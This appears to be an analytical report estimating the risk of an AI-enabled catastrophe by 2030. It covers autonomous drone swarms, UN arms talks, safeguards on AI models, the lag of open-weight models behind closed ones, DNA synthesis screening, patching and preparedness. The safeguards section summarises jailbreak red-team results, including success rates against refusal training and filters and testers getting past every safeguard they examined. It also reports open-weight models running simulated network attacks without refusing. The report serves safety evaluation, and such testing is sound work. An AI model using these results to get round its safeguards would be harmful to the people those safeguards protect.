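Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, criticised the argument in 2017. He expected defenders to find countermeasures, and doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians or that terrorists could obtain and coordinate huge numbers of military drones. Nets, jamming and guns already stop many drones. But jamming is less effective against drones that need no radio link, so autonomy weakens one of the main defences.

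The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how many drones it would take to cause mass casualties. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and Britain estimated that roughly 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year. If Ukraine used all of those drones and they caused all of those casualties, each casualty took about 11 drones. At that rate, a million casualties would take 11 million drones, and a million deaths would take many more. Civilians in an undefended city would be much easier targets. If half of the drones killed someone, two million drones would kill a million people and, at $500 each, would cost $1 billion.

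So a large government could probably afford such a weapon, but a terrorist group almost certainly couldn't. The government would also need reliable software, a way to deliver the drones and the intent to kill civilians on this scale. Governments with that intent already have other means, including artillery, starvation and, for some, nuclear weapons. Swarms add the most risk when a regime could not otherwise find enough soldiers willing to carry out mass killing. That could happen by 2030, but there is no public evidence that any government has built a swarm of this size.

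### The UN talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

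The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The countries agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" an international instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the talks to work out which weapons international law already forbids and which need regulation.

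The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The campaigners' disappointment seems justified for the period to September 2030. Even if the talks produce a treaty in 2028, countries would have to ratify it, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out. A treaty could still discourage other countries from buying or selling such weapons, but it would probably do little by 2030 to restrain a major power at war.

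This is also why the Delphi panel's estimate of a 43 percent cut may be too optimistic here. Safeguards against misuse do little to stop an army from developing autonomous weapons openly, under its own country's laws and often with help from AI companies. Reducing that risk depends on governments restraining themselves through testing, human control and agreements with rivals, which are hardest to agree on when war seems likely.

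### Whether deaths in a war fought with AI count

By 2030, almost any major war will involve some AI, whether in drones, planning or supply. The probability of an AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on which deaths count, much as it does for financial losses. Suppose a war kills 1.5 million people, weapons that use AI kill 400,000 of them, and the same war without AI would have killed 1.3 million. (These figures are invented.)

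| Deaths that count | Total | More than a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who died in the war | 1.5 million | Yes |
| People killed by weapons that use AI | 400,000 | No |
| Deaths that would not have happened without AI | 200,000 | No |

The last count is again the most relevant and the hardest to measure. It could be negative if AI made attacks more precise or ended the war sooner. It also depends on why the war began, because all 1.5 million deaths would count if a false warning from an AI system started it.

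Counting every death in an AI-assisted war would make the probability high. At least four wars that began after 1945 killed more than a million people by common estimates, including deaths from hunger and disease: those in Korea, Vietnam, Biafra and the Congo. At a rate of four in about 80 years, the chance that another begins in any five-year period is 22 percent, slightly more than the panel's whole business-as-usual figure of 21 percent. Not all of the deaths would come within those five years, and wars may have become more or less deadly since. Still, an expert who counted this way could have reached 12 percent without considering terrorists or hackers.

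The financial threshold is even lower. The World Bank estimated that direct damage in Ukraine rose by $24 billion during 2024, to $176 billion. Five more years at that rate would add $120 billion. That would qualify as a catastrophe if all damage in a war involving AI counts, though almost nobody would say AI caused it.

### How much these weapons add to the 12 percent

These weapons probably account for a small part of the panel's estimate if it includes only harm that would not have happened without AI. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

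| Route to catastrophe by 2030 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chemical, radiological and explosive attacks | 0.1–0.5 |
| A new nuclear power or group that succeeds because of AI | Less than 0.1 |
| Nuclear war that AI makes more likely | 0.2–2.4 |
| Mass killing with autonomous weapons | 0.1–0.5 |

Together they total between about 0.5 and 3.5 points. Nuclear war accounts for most of the upper end, so excluding accidental wars, as the survey's rule suggests, would lower the sum to not much more than one point.

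If the true figure is 2 percent, biological weapons also contribute 2 percent, and the risks are independent, cyberattacks would have to contribute about 8 percent for the total to reach the panel's 12 percent (1 − 0.88/0.98²). Someone who thinks a catastrophic cyberattack is less likely than that would need a much higher estimate for war, or a looser rule about which deaths and losses to blame on AI, to reach the same total.

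## Safeguards on AI models and the spread of open-weight models

Safeguards on AI models are among the quickest mitigations to add, because developers don't have to wait for a new law. Developers mainly use five kinds. The last column of the table is based on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once anyone can download the model |
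|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from training | The model never learns it | Mostly stays in place |
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines harmful requests | Users can often undo it |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | A separate system blocks dangerous questions and answers | The developer can't enforce it |
| Monitoring accounts | The developer looks for misuse and bans those responsible | The developer can't see most use |
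| Vetting users | Only approved people get the strongest capabilities | Everyone has access |

### Removing hazardous material from training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained language models on text from which they had removed biology useful for both medicine and weapons. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

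These models had about 7 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models of late 2026 have around 3 trillion. The result may not hold at that size, but there is some reason for optimism. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in the larger models.

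A model without this knowledge is less useful to people with a good reason to need it, such as vaccine researchers. The protein study mentions another technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use capability for trusted users and one without it.

### Refusals and filters

Refusal training is weak protection against people who try to get around it. In early 2025, Anthropic tested one of its models with 10,000 requests written to get around this training. The training alone stopped only 14 percent of them. Adding filters on inputs and outputs raised that to more than 95 percent.

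The filters had only a small effect on ordinary users, refusing an extra 0.38 percent of their requests. They also increased the computing required by about 24 percent. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed much less extra computing.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and an AI had written the requests, so skilled people might bypass the safeguards more often. When the company invited the public to try in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past every stage of the challenge. AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every model they had examined. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to do this rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That would stop most casual users, but probably not an organised group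 that had spent a year planning an attack.

Filters are harder to design for hacking than for biological weapons. Few people outside a laboratory need detailed help with a dangerous virus, but thousands of security workers search for software flaws every day, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 Anthropic announced it would no longer let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. That rule also excludes cryptographers who look for weaknesses so that others can fix them.

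Several leading open-weight models almost never refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Monitoring accounts and vetting users

Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request reveals, such as a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks. The evidence for how well it works consists mostly of cases that companies choose to publish. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. We can't calculate what percentage of harm this prevented without knowing how many networks it missed.

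The published cases also show that bans can come late. The criminal who used Claude for extortion in 2025 had stolen data from at least 17 organisations before being banned. Monitoring may therefore be better at ending a long campaign than at preventing one very damaging attack.

The main drawback of monitoring users is false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious harm. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 1,000 innocent people. If the company automatically banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 11 innocent users for each attacker. To avoid this, it needs people to review the flagged cases, which requires reading private conversations.

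Vetting requires people to show they can be trusted before they get the strongest capabilities, instead of giving everyone access by default. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mosk's study of the firms that got early access is good evidence that vetting helps defenders, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

Restricting access to AI models leaves out many honest people, especially at small firms and in poorer countries. A hospital's only security worker is less likely to get early access than a large software company, even though the hospital may be easier to attack. Access can also depend on nationality, since the US government's June order barred foreigners from using Mythos.

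### How far behind open-weight models are

The main objection is that most safeguards work only on models their developers control. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted this as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking AI from people who would misuse it.

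How soon attackers get such a model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first matched the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

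The lag was longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored 160, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 162. The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores come from only a few tests.

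The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may explain the difference. Public tests may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

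Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI's comparison. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, released in June, in simulated attacks on company networks. The lag of about five months is within the four to seven months AISI measured in July and shorter than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025.

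Martin reports that on one of the simulated networks, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Neither completed AISI's hardest test, although two newer OpenAI models did. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run, so almost anyone could afford one. But the networks had no human defenders, and AISI says the results don't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

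These results bear directly on the estimates for computer worms, because Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would let moderately skilled hackers write the rarest attack code. Such a model now seems to exist, at least as measured by AISI's simulated attacks, but nobody has publicly tested whether it lets those hackers write that code.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

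Moonshot's release is the best public test of whether an open-weight developer can limit hacking ability by itself. The model got better at hacking as Moonshot trained it, although the company had not set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two stages of training. Moonshot removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

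Moonshot then compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

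Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a strong hacking tool.

Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that had already been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that security experts rarely review. The DeepSeek score supports Moonshot's case, because if attackers could already download a model that solves 85.7 percent of the tasks, one that solves 81 percent adds much less danger than one that solves 90.5 percent would have. But the score also shows that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't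 match it.

The cuts did not obviously make the model worse at ordinary programming. By Moonshot's figures, it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But Moonshot did not publish a score on that test for the version without the cuts, so their effect on legitimate programmers is unknown.

### What a few months buy

If attackers get a capability six months after defenders, the benefit depends on how much defenders can fix in that time. Suppose a well-staffed software company fixes half of its remaining known flaws every two months. It would have 35 percent left after three months and 11 percent after six and a half. A hospital that needs a year to fix half of its flaws would still have 84 percent after three months and 69 percent after six and a half. The lag therefore benefits organisations that already have good security much more than others, unless somebody helps the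 others.

Vetted defenders with early access to a model have longer to prepare, because they can start before its public release. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But new closed models appear every few months, and each can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders who finish fixing one set may have to start on the next straight away.

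Biological risks are different because nobody can fix people's immune systems in six months. A lag helps against them only if governments use it to prepare, for example by improving synthesis screening or disease surveillance.

The lag is short compared with the survey's five-year period. Suppose closed models reached some dangerous capability today and open-weight models followed six and a half months later. Even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep it from attackers for only about 14 percent of the time left until the end of September 2030. If closed models reached it at the end of June 2029 instead, the safeguards would keep it from attackers for 43 percent of the remaining 15 months. So safeguards on closed models do most to lower the risk by 2030 if the most dangerous capabilities arrive late.

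The lag could also grow if governments restrict open-weight releases or developers stop publishing their best models. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up with today's closed ones during 2027, according to Martin.

### Whether attackers need more than a model

Some researchers think people exaggerate the danger from open-weight models, because a serious attacker needs much more than a model. Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Lambert thought an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and attackers still have to reach victims and cause harm before anyone responds.

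A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October led some people to call the month "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

His argument is a good reason not to expect a catastrophe soon after every release. But a quiet month or two is little evidence against a risk of several percent over five years. If the chance of catastrophe were 12 percent, spread evenly over that period, any given month would have about a 99.8 percent chance of passing without one. The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because AI agents can now carry out many of the steps in a cyberattack.

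Filtering training data may protect open-weight models too. *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's test suggest that this works better for biology than for hacking. A model can be very useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but hacking depends on the same understanding of code that makes a model good at programming. If every leading open-weight developer filtered out dual-use biology, the lag would matter less for biological weapons. But one developer that refused could undo much of the benefit, because attackers would choose its model.

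### How much of the fall from 21 to 12 percent safeguards could explain

Only new safeguards can explain the fall, because business as usual already includes existing practices. For example, the 21 percent figure should reflect the filters that Anthropic was using when the experts answered in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much new safeguards on closed models might reduce the risk. Suppose two thirds of the 21 points are cyber risk (14 points) and a sixth is biological (3.5 points), in line with the rough split of the 12 percent in the previous section. The other 3.5 points come mainly from governments and armies, which such safeguards would hardly affect. The calculation about the lag suggests that roughly 14 to 43 percent of the cyber risk depends on closed models. The share is probably higher for biological risk, because filtering could keep open-weight models further behind. All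 the percentages below are assumptions.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk that depends on closed models | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Biological risk that depends on closed models | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cut in those risks from new safeguards | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Points removed from the 21 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

In the middle case, new safeguards account for a little under a third of the nine-point fall. If open-weight developers also filtered their training data well enough to halve the remaining biological risk from their models, that would remove almost another point. Even in the optimistic case, more than two points of the fall must come from other measures.

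The 2025 forecast that safeguards could bring biological risk close to its baseline also assumed closed frontier models and mandatory synthesis screening.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel which mitigations would work, so we can't tell how much of the fall the experts credited to model safeguards. An expert who expected filters and bans on closed models to remove most of the nine points would have had to assume that open-weight models would fall much further behind, or that few serious attackers would use them. Evidence from late 2026 makes the first assumption hard to defend, and the second is doubtful for cyberattacks.

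## Defences outside the model: screening, patching, preparedness and law

Some defences work whichever AI model an attacker uses, because they protect the materials, software and people that an attack would involve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such measures "societal safeguards". They become more important as open-weight models improve.

### Screening DNA orders

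Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In synthesis screening, the company uses software to compare each order with a list of genetic sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order matches, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The company should refuse a suspicious order and, when appropriate, report it to the authorities. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent policies from governments and international bodies and finds that the policies largely agree on how to check customers.

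IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues for concentrating on DNA. Its authors and their partners assessed more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, and found none as promising. Nearly every way to engineer a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for glassware. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, roughly 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

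No US law requires every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the conditions for certification: suppliers must use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, and report flagged orders. A buyer who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

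This is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaces, which let suppliers vouch for themselves. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but says NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*).

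Outside the United States, the main legal pressure to screen comes from export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that suppliers in over 50 countries need to screen to comply with them, but regulators usually penalise suppliers only for shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on broader rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP found a German supplier that had already adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

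### How much screening catches

Members of the industry's voluntary screening consortium hold an estimated 80 percent of the world market, according to an undated NTI staff profile, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. That would leave about one order in five unscreened. The share of companies that screen may be lower, since the largest ones are more likely to have joined. IFP says only that voluntary screening has not reached a critical mass.

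Published tests of screening are discouraging but hard to interpret. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts that in 2024, researchers found 36 of 38 suppliers willing to provide material that could contribute to making a dangerous virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium, which objected that the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected to prominent laboratories at MIT, and said its members had screened them correctly. If so, the test doesn't show that a stranger would have received the same material. IFP reports that several unpublished studies also found screening across the industry inadequate, but outsiders can't check them.

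Screening can reduce risk without catching everyone, as long as someone follows up on refused orders. IFP modelled this with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In a simpler version, let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, through arrest or discouragement. A buyer who picks suppliers at random and keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*)). The table assumes screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders (*e* = 0.9), close to IFP's goal for 2030.

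| Suppliers that screen | No refusal ends the attempt | Half of refusals do | Every refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% (IFP's goal) | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

Refusals alone don't stop a buyer who never gives up, so the new duty to report flagged orders may matter as much as getting more suppliers to screen. These figures leave out people who never order because they fear getting caught. Counting them would make screening look more effective. The figures also assume that buyers can't tell which suppliers screen, which is why IFP opposes publishing lists of those that do.

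The rough split in the previous section attributed 3.5 of the panel's 21 points to biological weapons. If all of that risk depended on bought DNA, and 44 percent of attempts still succeeded, screening would remove about two points. The real figure would be lower because governments can make their own DNA. Still, two points would be a large benefit for the money, and IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent.

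The other worry is that AI will weaken screening. In one study, AI design software produced variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably catch. Developers have since updated the tools, and it is unclear how many of the variants would have worked. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the November policy a big step but say that AI agents and new laboratory methods may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio and are among the strongest supporters of screening, but they say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

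### Lone attackers and states

Screening is one of nine layered defences that RAND researchers proposed in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the defences' four aims: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring people from trying.

The researchers don't expect any single defence to stop every attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), an October article about their report, explains that they sorted attackers into six types. A lone person with little training may fail without information and materials. A state programme can usually get both, so other governments have to persuade its leaders that an attack would fail or not be worth the consequences. Threats work less well on a group with an extreme ideology, but defenders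 may have a better chance of disrupting it.

| | Lone attacker | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting information and materials | Often enough | Rarely enough |
| Detecting suspicious purchases | Useful if someone acts on the warning | Harder, since a state can use its own institutions |
| Threatening retaliation | Weak if the attacker doesn't care about survival | Strong if others can prove who was responsible |

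This distinction helps explain why people disagree about how much mitigation can achieve, since those who mainly fear lone attackers can expect much more from screening than those who mainly fear governments.

The RAND researchers considered only events at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, far above the survey's threshold. They concluded that the hardest defences would take more than four years to build. If governments had started in August 2026, those defences would be ready at the very end of the survey's period or later.

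### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Repairs have not kept up with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic, which gives selected defenders early access to its models through Project Glasswing, publishes a ledger of the flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to software maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix.

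That figure probably understates the benefit. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than the ledger's total, so the ledger must leave out some repairs or count them differently. Maintainers may also have received many of the reports only recently.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them because much of the work still depends on people. A company can run many copies of a model at once to look for flaws, but a maintainer then has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, fix it and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used software in their spare time. If a project can handle 10 reports a week and receives 50, its backlog grows by 40 a week. If AI doubled the speed of repair, the backlog would still grow by 30 a week.

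Large companies can do much better. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. But a fix protects only the computers that receive it, and a hospital may have to test each update on medical equipment it can't switch off. Attackers also learn that a flaw exists when its fix is published, which puts organisations that are slow to install it at greater risk for a while.

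Defenders don't need to fix every flaw at once, because attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of those recorded. At that rate, they would exploit about 68 of the 4,866 flaws in the ledger, although a project focused on important software may find more dangerous ones than usual. It is hard to know which flaws to fix first, but to prevent a $100 billion attack, the best candidates are those that could spread harm across many organisations, even if thousands of less serious ones have to wait.

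### Limiting the size of a disaster

Screening and patching mostly make disasters less likely, while preparedness mostly makes them smaller. Reducing their size still matters for the survey, because a smaller disaster may not reach a million deaths or $100 billion.

Preparedness can reduce the risk of an attack killing more than a million people even if it prevents no attacks. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people. Suppose the death toll follows a lognormal distribution with that median, and nine in ten such epidemics would kill between 100,000 and 62.5 million people, a range invented for illustration. About 68 percent of them would kill more than a million. If preparedness halved every death toll, that share would fall to about 55 percent. If it cut every death toll by 80 percent, the share would fall to 36 percent, a reduction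 of almost half.

Early detection could make such large reductions possible. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people. Health workers can then trace contacts and isolate patients before the numbers become unmanageable. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* judges that American systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, and recommends more testing of wastewater and air. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's biosecurity system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

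Good masks and clean indoor air can help before anyone has identified the disease. Vaccines take longer, and they have to be distributed as well as developed. IFP notes that even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest ever, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) points out that AI can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and medical countermeasures, but a recommendation alone does not create stockpiles of equipment such as masks.

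Long lockdowns might keep deaths far below the survey's threshold of a million but cost well over its threshold of $100 billion, so the outcome would still count as catastrophic. IFP expects the response to a near-future attack to look much like the response to COVID-19. By the survey's measure, masks, vaccines and early detection are more valuable than lockdowns because they can save lives without closing the economy.

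For cyberattacks, the best equivalent is fast recovery. If an attack costs the world $10 billion a day, cutting recovery time from two weeks to one reduces the loss from $140 billion to $70 billion. When NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff found that a vital part of its network records had survived only on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Maersk then rebuilt its network in about ten days. Organisations that keep backups offline and practise restoring them can recover without relying on such luck.

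Preparedness can also make attacks less likely. RAND's report treats it as deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain from a disease that doctors can quickly contain. This might influence a government or a group with political aims, but it would do little to discourage someone satisfied with causing any harm at all.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Late 2026 has plenty of new commitments on AI, but companies can ignore many of them without breaking a law.

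| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| US directive of June 2026 | Binding | Suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
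| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies agreed to internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The EU has the broadest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under EU law since August 2025, and the law lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw these powers as the earliest plausible way for a government to block a release. The strictest duties also apply to open-weight models that are capable enough, but the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

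State laws in the US require less. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law is due to follow in January 2027. Both mainly require companies to say how they will manage catastrophic risks and to report when something goes wrong. These rules can expose a careless developer, but they don't set a maximum level of risk.

The June directive shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. But its effect on hacking was short-lived, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, became available for anyone to download 145 days later.

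The White House accord dates from 29 September 2026. In December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know what the auditors will check. Federal officials' consultations with AI companies about the risks of new models were also voluntary in September, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

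Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). It might help companies warn one another about an attack, but it includes no penalty for those that don't.

Voluntary promises can still lead to law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in June to ask for mandatory DNA screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require screening, with audits, by every supplier selling to American customers. NTI hopes Congress will pass a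 law early in its next term.

### Which scenario the world is in

The survey's business-as-usual scenario assumed no new AI-specific mitigations, which is no longer true. Since the experts answered in late 2025, Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest hacking models, AI has helped companies fix thousands of flaws, and the US government has adopted stricter DNA screening. The EU and California rules are weaker evidence of change, because governments had adopted both before the survey ended and the experts could have counted them as existing practice.

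It is harder to say whether these efforts count as pragmatic mitigations, because the survey did not list any. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) provides one outside standard for biology. Its priorities include filters on biological design tools, better disease surveillance, and enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment. By that standard, governments have started the work, but much of it remains undone.

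Delay matters because the survey covers only five years. The new screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, when about 36 of the survey's 60 months will remain. If the danger is constant, halving the risk from then on would cut the five-year risk by only 30 percent. Measures starting then would have to remove about 72 percent of the remaining risk to achieve the 43 percent cut that the panel expected. They could remove less if most of the danger comes late in the period, as it might if AI keeps improving quickly.

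Progress is also uneven. Large software companies and the leading American AI developers already do much of what pragmatic mitigations might involve, while small hospitals, private buyers of DNA and armies building autonomous weapons are still much closer to business as usual.

The world in December 2026 is therefore somewhere between the two scenarios, and people's current protection is probably closer to business as usual. On the panel's figures, 12 percent is too low for current policies, since even the midpoint between the scenarios would be 16.5 percent. Reaching the second scenario would require governments to carry out the measures they have announced, extend them to the people and companies they leave out, and pay for defences they may never need.

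## What evidence would raise or lower the estimate

The panel's 12 percent estimate dates from November 2025. Anyone using it now has to decide how far later events should move it and what evidence to look for before September 2030.

### Updating with odds

A probability of 12 percent equals odds of 12 to 88, or about 0.136. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability.

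Suppose that an AI-enabled attack costing more than $10 billion would precede the catastrophe in 60 percent of the futures that end in one, and would also happen in 20 percent of the futures that don't. Such an attack would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and would raise the probability of catastrophe from 12 percent to about 29 percent (odds of 0.409). Evidence with a ratio of one third would lower it from 12 percent to about 4 percent.

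Far weaker evidence would bring the estimate below ten percent. A likelihood ratio of 0.81 is enough, as are two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 0.9 each. Nobody can judge a laboratory trial or a new law that precisely, so two people who agree about almost everything could easily end up on opposite sides of ten percent.

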